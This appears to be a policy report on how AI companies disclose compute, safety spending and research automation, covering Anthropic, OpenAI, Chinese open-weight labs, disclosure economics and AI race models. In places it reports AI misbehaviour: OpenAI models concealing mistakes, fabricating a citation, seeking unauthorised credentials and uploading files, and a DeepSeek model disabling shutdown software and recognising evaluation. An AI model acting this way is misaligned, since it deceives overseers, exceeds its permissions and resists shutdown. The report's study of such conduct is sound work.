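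When OpenAI restricted one model, its researchers used most of the freed compute on other models. A company that announces a pause on a single model may therefore be training as much as before, and outsiders can find out only if it also reports its total compute.

A safety share based on a single sample week can be misleading. OpenAI says most of the Astra compute in its data between 20 July and 6 August was for testing safety and security improvements. If it had published a safety share for those weeks using Anthropic's method, the figure might have been unusually high.

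OpenAI also said that it and other companies should have to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems improve themselves.

### Incident reports

On 16 September OpenAI published reports on six incidents from the previous six months, along with a voluntary framework for reporting such incidents. According to Scripps News, OpenAI's models had concealed mistakes, fabricated a citation, sought credentials they were not authorised to have and uploaded files to the public internet. The company promised to publish more reports regularly.

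A week earlier, Fortune had reported that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that OpenAI had not disclosed the incident. Under a voluntary framework, the company decides what is worth reporting.

### A new measure in November

OpenAI disclosed more in November, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal record of log-perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Log-perplexity measures prediction error, and is the same kind of loss that OpenAI had forecast for GPT-4. The figure was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8.

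Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that. OpenAI still does not publish how much compute produced these losses.

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the disclosure but pointed out that the measure covers only pre-training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are nearly three years apart but score almost the same, so the measure misses most of OpenAI's progress in that time. Scores also depend on the test text and on how a model splits text into tokens, which makes it hard to compare companies.

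He quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who thinks perplexity tracks the pace of AI much better than compute alone, because much of the acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. If so, a FLOP total becomes less informative each year, since the same number of operations produces a better model.

### What each company gave and left out

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
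|---|---|---|
| AI's part in research | Claude leads 26% of the work | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday |
| Human involvement | About 50 agent transcripts a week reach a person | People intervened in over half of successful 4–8 hour tasks |
| Safety's share of research compute | About 6%, in one week | Not given |
| Changes in compute allocation | None reported | Percentage changes in reinforcement learning |
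| Total research compute, in FLOP or chips | None reported | Not given |
| Loss in pre-training | None reported | Published in November |

Mulani and Whittlestone's proposed training run report would have supplied the information in the fifth row for each large run, but not how a company divides its compute between safety and capability. Anthropic has therefore volunteered a fact about its priorities that the proposal left out, while withholding the totals that were central to the proposal.

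### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic also publishes a list of what it intends to do about safety and by when. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the company's main safety policy, has a section on this Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic hopes that announcing its goals will push departments to work together on them. The version of 19 October 2026 has five goals with dates:

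| Goal | Target date |
|---|---|
| Propose how governments can support embedded outside evaluators | 15 December 2026 |
| Investigate some cyberattacks that misuse its models with little or no human work | 1 January 2027 |
| Keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for problems | 1 January 2027 |
| Propose ways for governments to target the pace of AI development, or explain why not | 15 January 2027 |
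| Achieve a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 |

None of these has a budget, a number of staff or an amount of compute attached. The public version has redactions, though all full-time employees can read the full text.

If Anthropic misses a goal, it posts an update. It reserves the right to change the roadmap but says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it fell short. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that the items are "public goals" and not commitments.

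The updates so far are fairly candid. Anthropic postponed one deadline, for exploring extreme security measures, from 15 May to 30 September so that the same staff could work on more ordinary security. In October it judged that it had "broadly achieved" the goal, although it had given less attention to the physical security controls. Anthropic itself also judged that its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposals to governments that Anthropic (2026) published in June, met its goal of a roadmap for policymakers.

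Anthropic completed its goal on automated red-teaming before the January 2027 deadline. Its system matched or beat the best human attack on the company's biological-weapons safeguards in all 24 comparisons.

For its alignment goal, Anthropic had promised to thoroughly test its arguments that its models are safe, and to use interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as part of its checks. In the original entry, it expressed moderate confidence in the interpretability work and high confidence in the rest. By October it had made interpretability a regular part of its assessments, but had tested its safety arguments less extensively than it intended. It then retired the goal while it considered a replacement. Alignment, one of the roadmap's four main areas, now has no dated target.

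Anthropic also thinks its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, months before the deadline for the security improvements.

### What outside evaluators could check

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and did not think the evidence adequately supported the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions. METR's earlier research had shown that people are poor at answering such surveys accurately. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic had overlooked the chance that research could speed up greatly before AI fully automates it.

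The September index avoids some of these problems. It uses work records instead of a survey, and its scale registers partial automation. Anthropic also announced that it would embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measurements like those in the report.

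METR published the first substantial result of deep access on 5 November. Its main finding, as Mowshowitz summarises it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that capabilities were advancing at about twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research. This suggests that Claude's growing share of the work affects the speed of progress, which the 26 per cent figure could not establish.

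Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still state its overall conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, whereas the OECD only tells companies to leave out confidential material.

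METR's main conclusions concern the speed of research, and no embedded evaluator appears to have published a check of the 26 per cent or 6 per cent figures. Checking the 6 per cent figure would be straightforward for an evaluator with access to Anthropic's computing job records, who could reclassify a sample of jobs and see whether the share held up over several months.

The evaluators' independence is a separate problem. METR does not accept payment for evaluating companies' models, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. A company that dislikes a finding could refuse access next time. Anthropic's December proposal is supposed to cover how governments could fund evaluators and protect their independence.

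### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

It is less clear whether other large developers have published comparable reports. Reuters and Ghaffary covered Anthropic's measurements alongside OpenAI's disclosures in September and mentioned no similar ones from Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. That is only weak evidence that none existed then, and no evidence about later months. Alphabet has reported that AI generates half of the new code at Google, but that figure is little guide to who leads the research and does not measure compute. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that AI companies should rely on independent evaluators and advisers to ensure that their models are safe.

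## What Chinese developers publish

Chinese developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, often publish the number of parameters in a model and the number of tokens used to train it, which together are enough to calculate training compute. OpenAI and Anthropic keep both numbers private. The Chinese developers publish less about chips and cost, and very little about safety test results.

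### Calculating compute from the technical reports

DeepSeek describes two models, V4-Pro and V4-Flash, in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, published *GLM-5* (2026), and MiniMax published *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). Moonshot, which makes the Kimi chatbot, published *Kimi K2* (2025), and Alibaba published a technical report on Qwen 3 in 2025. Some of these companies have since released newer models.

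All of these are mixture-of-experts models like DeepSeek-V3, so the short formula, C ≈ 6 · P · D, uses only the active parameters:

| Developer and model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Calculated compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 |
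| Alibaba, Qwen 3 (largest) | 235 billion | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| Moonshot, Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek, V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| MiniMax, M2 | 230 billion | 9.8 billion | 29.2 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 |

Anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters but cannot tell from the weights how many tokens the developer trained it on. Outsiders would need hardware figures to check that number.

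V4-Pro's calculated compute is 3 per cent below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the formula leaves out post-training. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then used more than ten of them as teachers for the final model. It describes this process at length but gives no compute total for it. The training that turned V3's base into R1 took about 5 per cent as many GPU-hours as V3 itself. If post-training added the same proportion to V4-Pro's compute, the total would exceed the threshold. Open-source models above the threshold lose their exemption from the EU's documentation duties.

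MiniMax disclosed that it tried versions of M2 in which some layers compare each token only with nearby ones, which saves computation. It trained them for "hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens", but dropped the idea because they did worse on long texts. At M2's size, each trillion tokens takes about 5.9 × 10^22 FLOP, or 3.4 per cent of the compute for the final model. Unlike the Frontier Model Forum, Casper and colleagues would count the compute for these experiments, but MiniMax's token count is too rough to calculate a total.

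### When one of the numbers is missing

Moonshot announced a much larger model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. The launch post by Kimi (2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters and includes more than 30 benchmark results, but does not disclose the token count, training hardware or cost. Moonshot promises more about training in a separate technical report. The model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 104 billion active parameters.

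From the launch post and model card alone, a reader can calculate K3's training compute per trillion tokens (6.2 × 10^23 FLOP), but not the total. K3 would pass the European threshold at 16 trillion tokens, barely more than K2's 15.5 trillion. It very probably did, since the other models in the table all used at least 28.5 trillion. Moonshot also claims that K3 has about 2.5 times K2's "scaling efficiency", but this is a ratio, like the compute figures in OpenAI's GPT-4 report, and does not give K3's compute.

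A company that sells access to a model without releasing the weights can also withhold the parameter count. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes how to estimate a model's size from how many facts it can reproduce. For four Kimi models with a published size of 1 trillion parameters, the method estimated sizes from 682 billion to 1.4 trillion. Even a perfect estimate of total size would not reveal the number of active parameters or training tokens, so the method is a poor substitute for disclosure.

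### Chips, GPU-hours and cost

DeepSeek's V3 report gave the type of chip, the GPU-hours and a cost. *DeepSeek-V4* gives none of these in its account of pre-training, although it lists the learning rates. DeepSeek says it tested a method of overlapping computation and communication on both Nvidia and Huawei Ascend chips, but that does not show which chips trained the model.

Z.ai takes pride in having adapted GLM-5 to seven Chinese chip platforms:

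- Huawei Ascend
- Moore Threads
- Hygon
- Cambricon
- Kunlunxin
- MetaX
- Enflame

This shows customers where they can run the model. In the introduction to *GLM-5*, Z.ai does not say which chips it used for training. Z.ai also explains that it changed part of a design borrowed from DeepSeek because DeepSeek had chosen V3's number of attention heads to suit Nvidia's H800. That suggests Z.ai had other chips in mind for running GLM-5, but not necessarily for training it.

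MiniMax does not mention chips, GPU-hours or cost in its sections on M2's architecture and training data. Alibaba earned neither the hardware point nor the cost point for Qwen 3 in the 2025 transparency index.

Without these figures, outsiders have to estimate from V3's. If V4-Pro needed as much chip time per operation as V3, its pre-training would have taken about 8.2 million GPU-hours and cost about $16 million at $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek may have used different chips at a different price, so the estimate could be far off. It also leaves out the experiments and the specialist models.

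### Export controls and other explanations for silence

US export controls could give a Chinese company that had obtained banned chips a reason not to name them in a technical report. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, dates the first controls on the most powerful training chips to October 2022. The United States extended them to the H800 a year later, according to Lynskey's teaching slides, *LLM History Series*. heise online's report that DeepSeek had 10,000 banned H100s makes this motive plausible, but it does not show that DeepSeek used them for V4 or left out the hardware for that reason.

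Two facts count against export controls as a general explanation for why developers withhold compute figures. DeepSeek published its H800 hours for V3 in December 2024 and for R1 in September 2025, well after the ban on selling that chip to China. US controls don't stop OpenAI and Anthropic from buying Nvidia's best chips, yet both companies earned no compute points in the 2025 index.

Politics may also play a part. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) notes that China wants to become self-sufficient in every layer of AI technology. A company might therefore prefer to advertise its support for Chinese chips and keep quiet about its use of American ones. Z.ai's list of chips fits that explanation, but the list is also useful to Chinese customers. DeepSeek may have grown tired of arguments about its $5.6 million figure. Both explanations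 are conjecture.

The commercial explanation needs fewer assumptions, though no direct evidence settles the matter. Publishing GPU-hours helps rivals work out a company's costs, and users don't need the figures to run the model. Z.ai's Hong Kong prospectus shows that it also rents much of its computing, so some details may belong to its suppliers.

### Why they publish designs but few safety results

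Open-weight developers have good reasons to describe how their models are built. Anyone who downloads a model can find its parameter count, so developers gain little by hiding it. Other companies also need to know the design to run the model properly. Moonshot, for instance, recommends running K3 on systems with at least 64 AI chips and says it is working with hosting companies and open-source programmers on the technical details.

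Publishing technical detail also helps developers advertise their models. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* (2025) describes Chinese labs becoming "much less secretive" as they promoted their models abroad. MiniMax put its model's small number of active parameters in the title of its report, since a model that needs less computation per token is cheaper to run.

Safety results do less to attract developers who compare models on price and performance, and bad results could put customers off. The table of contents in *DeepSeek-V4* lists sections on architecture, infrastructure, training and benchmarks, including one on Chinese writing, but none on safety.

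According to Arab48, DeepSeek says in a general document about its models that it carries out safety evaluations and adversarial tests, and admits that it cannot fully prevent the models from giving false information. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* found that DeepSeek clarified how it acquired V3's training data, but not whether items such as e-books came from web crawling or existing datasets.

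Open weights also make a safety result less informative, because users can retrain a model to remove its refusals. The version a company offers in China may also behave differently from the one it releases for download. ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* compared four models downloaded from the Hugging Face website with the versions that China's internet regulator had approved. Both problems are reasons to test more versions, but they don't justify publishing nothing.

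Outsiders can do some of this testing themselves. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, put DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash through 34 evaluations in October 2026. After a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests, but in only 2 per cent when told to allow shutdown. Fangcun used DeepSeek's public interface and received no money or special access. It warned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated. Tests like these on a finished model cannot show how many GPU-hours its developer used to build it.

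### How many releases have safety results

SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm, tried to count how often Chinese developers publish safety results. Its October 2026 review covers 857 models that nine companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Indian Express lists the companies as Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Z.ai.

| Finding | Releases | Share |
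|---|---|---|
| Safety result tied to the specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Of these, result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

That leaves 13 releases, which presumably came with some safety information but no result that met the review's definition.

SemiAnalysis counted a result only if it was a number or a substantive finding about a named model. The result could concern harmful output, toxicity, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities or attempts to get around safeguards. SemiAnalysis did not count general claims that a company had evaluated a model or trained it to be safe, and it did not apply one model's result to other sizes or versions.

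This last rule makes the percentage hard to interpret. If a company released a model in ten sizes and published a full set of results for only the most capable one, it would score 10 per cent. The 857 models also include 116 research models, which few people may use. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking companies by their percentages, because companies name and divide their releases differently, and added that they may have run tests that they did not publish.

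The timing depends less on how companies divide their releases. For 22 of the 31 models with a result, the result became available only after launch.

SemiAnalysis gives no comparable figures for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety reports for some major models, but the review does not show how they would score if every size and minor version counted. Comparing only each company's flagship models might be more useful. SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biological dangers and loss of control.

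The 47-page technical report on Kimi K3 may be a partial disclosure. *Kimi K3*, a set of notes on the report by Diogenes / Oratis, mentions an evaluation of the model's cyber capabilities.

### The Chinese commitments of December 2024

China has its own voluntary scheme. In December 2024, the AI Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body, organised the AI Safety Commitments. Seventeen companies signed, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu.

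Much of the content resembles the Seoul commitments, including promises to test models for risks and do safety research. Companies also agreed to disclose their safety practices and their models' capabilities, suitable uses and limits. The commitments do not include disclosing training compute, spending or a safety budget. A company can fulfil the transparency promise with a general document like DeepSeek's, which would earn no credit in the SemiAnalysis review.

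Later developments have mostly concerned testing and official guidance:

- **Testing:** The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, has run a safety benchmark since April 2024 and announced new evaluations for 2026. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* explains that CAICT works with the alliance to persuade companies to take part.
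- **A national safety body:** The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, mainly represents China in international discussions. When Singer and colleagues studied it that June, it did not appear to be set up to test Chinese models itself.
- **Guidance on risks:** A new version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2026, warns that models may deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or obtain resources without permission. According to SemiAnalysis, it does not impose duties that depend on a model's capabilities.

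Press accounts of the SemiAnalysis review do not break down the releases by year, so they cannot show whether companies published more safety results after signing.

### What companies file with the authorities

Chinese companies give their government information that they do not have to publish. The 2023 rules on generative AI require a safety review before a company launches a consumer service, as Lynskey notes, and require many services to file information about their algorithms. If officials inspect a service, the company must explain the sources, size and types of its training data, how it labelled the data and how its algorithm works. The regulator publishes the names of approved services but not their safety assessments.

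Officials could calculate compute from the size of the training data if they also knew how many active parameters the model has. The rules do not specifically require companies to report FLOP, GPU-hours or cost.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which outside reviewers grade companies' safety practices, also mentions binding Chinese rules on labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. Some reviewers thought these rules, together with voluntary national standards, made Chinese companies more accountable than Western ones on certain indicators. This is compatible with SemiAnalysis's criticism, which concerns the risks of the most capable models, whereas China's binding rules mainly cover applications and their effects on users. A company could therefore comply with strict content rules and publish nothing about whether its model helps with cyberattacks.

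### Did signing in Seoul change Zhipu?

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments in May 2024. If signing had made it more open, it should now disclose more than Chinese rivals that did not sign.

Chinese developers do not publish their training compute. Zhipu publishes parameter and training token counts for GLM-5, as DeepSeek and MiniMax do for their models. Zhipu had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, but it disclosed its spending on research compute because it listed in Hong Kong. MiniMax, which had not signed, disclosed its spending for the same reason.

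Safety is a fairer test of the Seoul commitments' effect than compute, since the commitments did not include disclosing compute figures. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) calls Z.ai "more transparent than its Chinese peers" and credits it with building some safety research into its products. The Chinese commitments do not easily explain the difference, because DeepSeek and Alibaba also signed them.

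Signing the Seoul commitments may have affected Zhipu's rating, but a company that was already more open, or more interested in customers abroad, would also have been more likely to sign. Comparing Zhipu's safety disclosures before and after May 2024 with those of a similar company that never signed would provide better evidence.

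## Why developers publish or withhold, and whether publication speeds a race

Zhipu and MiniMax disclosed what they spend on research compute because they wanted to sell shares in Hong Kong. A developer with no such reason has to decide whether disclosure is worthwhile. Compute is a poor fit for a well-known argument in economics, which predicts that nearly every company will disclose because outsiders assume the worst about one that stays silent. Models of technology races also suggest that more openness could sometimes be dangerous.

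### Why silence should look bad

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. In Milgrom's paper, *Good News and Bad News*, a salesman knows several facts about a product. He can hide them but can't lie about them, because the buyer could ask for a demonstration or because the law punishes false advertising. Milgrom showed that if disclosure is free and the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, the buyer should assume the hidden facts are very bad. The salesman then does best by disclosing everything.

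Economists call this unravelling. Suppose companies' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each company wants outsiders to rate it as highly as possible. If all stay silent, outsiders rate every company at the average, 50. Any company above 50 then gains by proving its quality. The companies that remain silent average 25, so those above 25 disclose too. The average of the silent companies drops to 12.5, and the process continues until only the worst company has nothing to gain by disclosing.

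In the early 1980s Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure. Call the cost c, on the same scale as quality, and let t be the quality at which a company is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. Everyone below t stays silent, so outsiders rate silent companies at t/2. A company exactly at the threshold gets t − c if it discloses and t/2 if it doesn't:

t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

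With a cost of 10, companies with quality below 20 stay silent. The cutoff is twice the cost because each company that joins the silent group raises the group's average quality, which makes silence look less bad. At a cost of 50 or more, no company gains by disclosing, since even one with quality 100 would keep at most 50 after the cost, and it gets 50 by staying silent.

Disclosure can harm a company even when it involves little paperwork. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* defines information as proprietary if disclosing it lowers the company's value, for instance because rivals can use it. Google made this kind of objection when it declined to give the transparency index its model costs.

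### Why compute figures don't unravel

In the simple model, the best companies disclose and the worst stay silent. But in the 2025 transparency index, IBM and Writer published their training compute while OpenAI and Anthropic, which make much stronger models, did not. This could happen if disclosure hurts frontier companies more than others, but not if it hurts all companies equally. Suppose outsiders rate a silent company at 25. A company of quality 40 that loses 10 by disclosing is left with 30, so it discloses. A company of quality 90 that would lose 70 by disclosing would be left with 20, so it stays silent.

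Frontier developers plausibly lose more from disclosure, because more rivals are trying to catch up with them. They also gain less from it, because customers can judge a model by trying it and don't need a FLOP total.

Unravelling also requires outsiders to agree on which figures are bad news, because otherwise they can't assume the worst about a missing one. An investor might take a large compute total as a sign of strength, while a climate researcher might see waste and a regulator might see a reason for extra duties. DeepSeek attracted attention with a small number, but a company raising money for data centres might prefer a large one. A regulator could create pressure to disclose by presuming that any undeclared model is above the threshold, which would give developers a reason to prove that their models are below it.

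Verification is a bigger problem. Milgrom's salesman can't misreport, but a developer can choose a counting rule that makes its total several times smaller, and outsiders often lack the data to check even the arithmetic. An honest company gains little by publishing a number that a dishonest one could claim as easily. Readers also can't tell whether a single total leaves out discarded runs, so they can't detect withholding as the argument requires.

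Even when the conditions hold, people are not always suspicious enough of silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a laboratory game in which some players held private information and could choose to reveal it. These players revealed good news and hid bad news, and many of the other players were too trusting when nothing was revealed, unless they received repeated feedback. Readers of AI companies' reports rarely get such feedback, because withheld compute figures usually never come out.

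### A race in which safety costs speed

Whether publication helps people outside the company depends partly on how rivals react. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

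The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. For example, a team with capability 1.5 that chooses safety 0.9 scores 0.6 and loses to a team with capability 1.2 that chooses safety 0.4 and scores 0.8. The chance of disaster is then 60 per cent.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

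When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead, Δ. The second team could win by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would also be its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. It has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to the maximum of 1. With enmity (e) at 1 and a lead (Δ) of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. Doubling the lead cuts the chance to 40 per cent, and with no lead the safety level is zero.

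If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take big risks and strong ones take smaller risks. A very risky winner then requires every team to be weak. With public information, it only requires the top two to be close. As µ rises and skill matters more than corner-cutting, it becomes unlikely that every team is weak much faster than it becomes unlikely that the top two are close. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived give these chances of disaster for two teams:

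| Setting | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capabilities from 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, capabilities from 0 to 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both rows, because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners is worthwhile. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real AI teams were close to this state of ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be. That argument is less convincing now that developers can forecast a model's loss from its compute before they train it.

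The practical choice is therefore between private and public information, and which is safer depends on µ and the level of enmity. At an enmity of 0.5, public information is safer until µ reaches about 1.7 and more dangerous after that. At an enmity of 1, it is never safer than private information. Nobody has measured µ or enmity for AI companies, so the model shows only that publication could raise the danger.

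### When luck decides the race

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If k is a state's capability minus its safety level, its chance of beating its rival is

P = e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and m is the race's "decisiveness". A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning when m is 1, 73 per cent when m is 10 and over 99 per cent when m is 50.

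Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is less risky than private information except when decisiveness is high, meaning that luck plays little part in who wins. Close rivals cut corners because a small gain in speed might win the race. When luck plays a large part, the gain helps them little, so they keep their safety measures. In one example, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, private information becomes less risky once decisiveness reaches 6, where a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time. With no luck involved, the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues put the risk in this example at about 49 per cent with either kind of information, so secrecy would hardly help even then.

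Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with cases from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its missiles without proof, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the United States was far behind. The United States built missiles quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate public figures might have prevented that panic. Sputnik had the opposite effect, because it proved in public that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the United States sped up its own delayed satellite programme. These cases show that both reactions happen, but they were picked to fit the model and are better evidence about speed than about safety.

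Another result covers races in which the loser's safety matters as well as the winner's, which is relevant to AI because companies that are behind also train and release powerful models. Both sides invest less in safety in such a race, because each bears the burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit. This can halve the level of safety when neither side has information about capabilities, enmity is at its maximum and both contribute equally to the risk.

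### Capabilities and goals

In a 2017 article on openness in AI development, Nick Bostrom wrote that openness about goals and safety measures was plausibly good. But he thought openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could make the competition closer, leaving the leading developer less room for safety measures that slow it down.

The distinction helps sort the disclosures developers make or could make. Rivals can learn from a planned training run's size and dates how close a company may be to its next advance. They learn much less from the compute total of a model already on sale, since they can test the model. The share of research compute spent on safety, like Anthropic's 6 per cent, mostly concerns priorities. Disclosing it could lower enmity if it reassures rivals that the company isn't neglecting safety, but a low figure could equally convince them that everyone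 else is racing.

### Publishing compute spending every day

One proposal would require each large laboratory to publish its total compute spending almost daily, audited and split between training and running models. It assumes that the first company to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, would gain a permanent advantage, and that a company would secretly spend as much as possible to secure that advantage. Rivals and the public would watch the figures and raise the alarm if one company's spending jumped. Executives who under-reported would face severe penalties.

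The proposal is for a regulation, which fits the disclosure argument. A company about to win such a prize would give up almost anything to stay silent, so it would never disclose voluntarily.

The race models are less favourable to disclosure. A permanent advantage for the winner makes losing much worse, which the models treat as high enmity. If a small lead in performance also usually decides who wins, public information can be more dangerous than private information. Rivals might infer from a jump in spending that they have weeks left to catch up. The proposal relies on them to raise the alarm but has no plan for what happens next, and they could respond by dropping their own safety tests. But a steady record could also prevent false alarms like the one over Soviet missiles.

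Spending is also awkward to measure daily. A company that owns its chips has paid for them whether they are busy or idle, so it could move them all to one secret run without spending more. Chip-hours would be a better measure, but only if the company broke them down by project. A total would not have shown OpenAI's shift away from Astra in August 2026.

### The four options in AI 2040

AI 2040, a scenario with a set of policy plans, contains a much broader proposal. In its Plan A, the United States and China agree to limit AI development and check each other's compliance. It considers four levels of transparency, the last of which belongs to an alternative plan that halts large-scale research:

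| Option | What people outside the data centres learn | Rough guess at the share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost all algorithms, experiments and training runs, immediately | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Reports that both governments approve, with some redactions | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing, because researchers and auditors stay on site | 14% |
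| Shutdown of compute-intensive research | Declarations of compute, backed by inspections | None, as there is no new progress |

Model weights stay secret under the first three options, but companies still sell access to the models. AI 2040 recommends total research transparency because it considers bad regulation more dangerous than secret projects, and because outside experts can correct officials and companies only if they see the same evidence.

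It also argues that companies would stop racing for better algorithms if rivals received each discovery at once. The formula Δ/e can be used to test this. Sharing discoveries lowers safety by narrowing the lead (Δ), but it also raises safety by reducing enmity (e), because coming second becomes less painful. A lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.8 give a safety level of 0.5. If openness halves both, safety stays at 0.5. If it halves the lead but reduces enmity only to 0.6, safety falls to 0.33. Enmity might well fall proportionally less than the lead, since companies and countries would still compete over chips and data.

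AI 2040 also counts laggards catching up as a benefit, because no single company or country could then dominate. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, however, a laggard whose rivalry with the leader is only moderately hostile uses the risky technology only if it catches up. Helping it catch up could therefore lead to more actors using the technology before anyone has made it safe.

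The agreement between governments has to make up for these effects. Armstrong and colleagues accept that teams that trust each other could agree to more safety than the race would allow, and note that secrecy makes such agreements harder to reach. If the United States and China limited the pace of development, a close race would be less dangerous because neither side could speed up to get ahead.

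Total research transparency could hardly begin as a voluntary scheme, since AI 2040 itself expects the leading companies and much of the US government to oppose it. AI 2040 also concedes that companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them, the same problem Mulani and Whittlestone foresaw with reports on dangerous-capability tests. The shutdown option requires the least information about research, but it depends entirely on accurate compute declarations.

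### What it would take to verify a compute claim

According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, outsiders can already verify, or will soon be able to verify, the amount of compute and how a developer divides it between training and running models. Chips are physical objects in large buildings, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones. Outsiders can't yet reliably verify what goes on inside a model.

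To confirm a developer's total for one model, an inspector would need:

- a complete inventory of the developer's chips, owned and rented, so that no cluster is missing
- a record of when the chips ran and how hard they worked
- job records that connect this work to particular models
- a counting rule for experiments, discarded versions and teacher models

The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists four sources of evidence: human auditors, software logs that are hard to falsify, measurements made by the hardware, and whistleblowers. Each provides evidence that the others don't. For example, auditors can judge whether a company has labelled an experiment honestly, and a whistleblower might be the only person to mention a cluster missing from the inventory.

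Cloud companies could help by checking that a customer has notified its government before renting it enough chips for a very large training run. But this provides no independent check on developers that use their own data centres, and most of the companies that named a compute provider in the 2025 transparency index used their own. A developer could also avoid the check by renting chips in a country outside the scheme.

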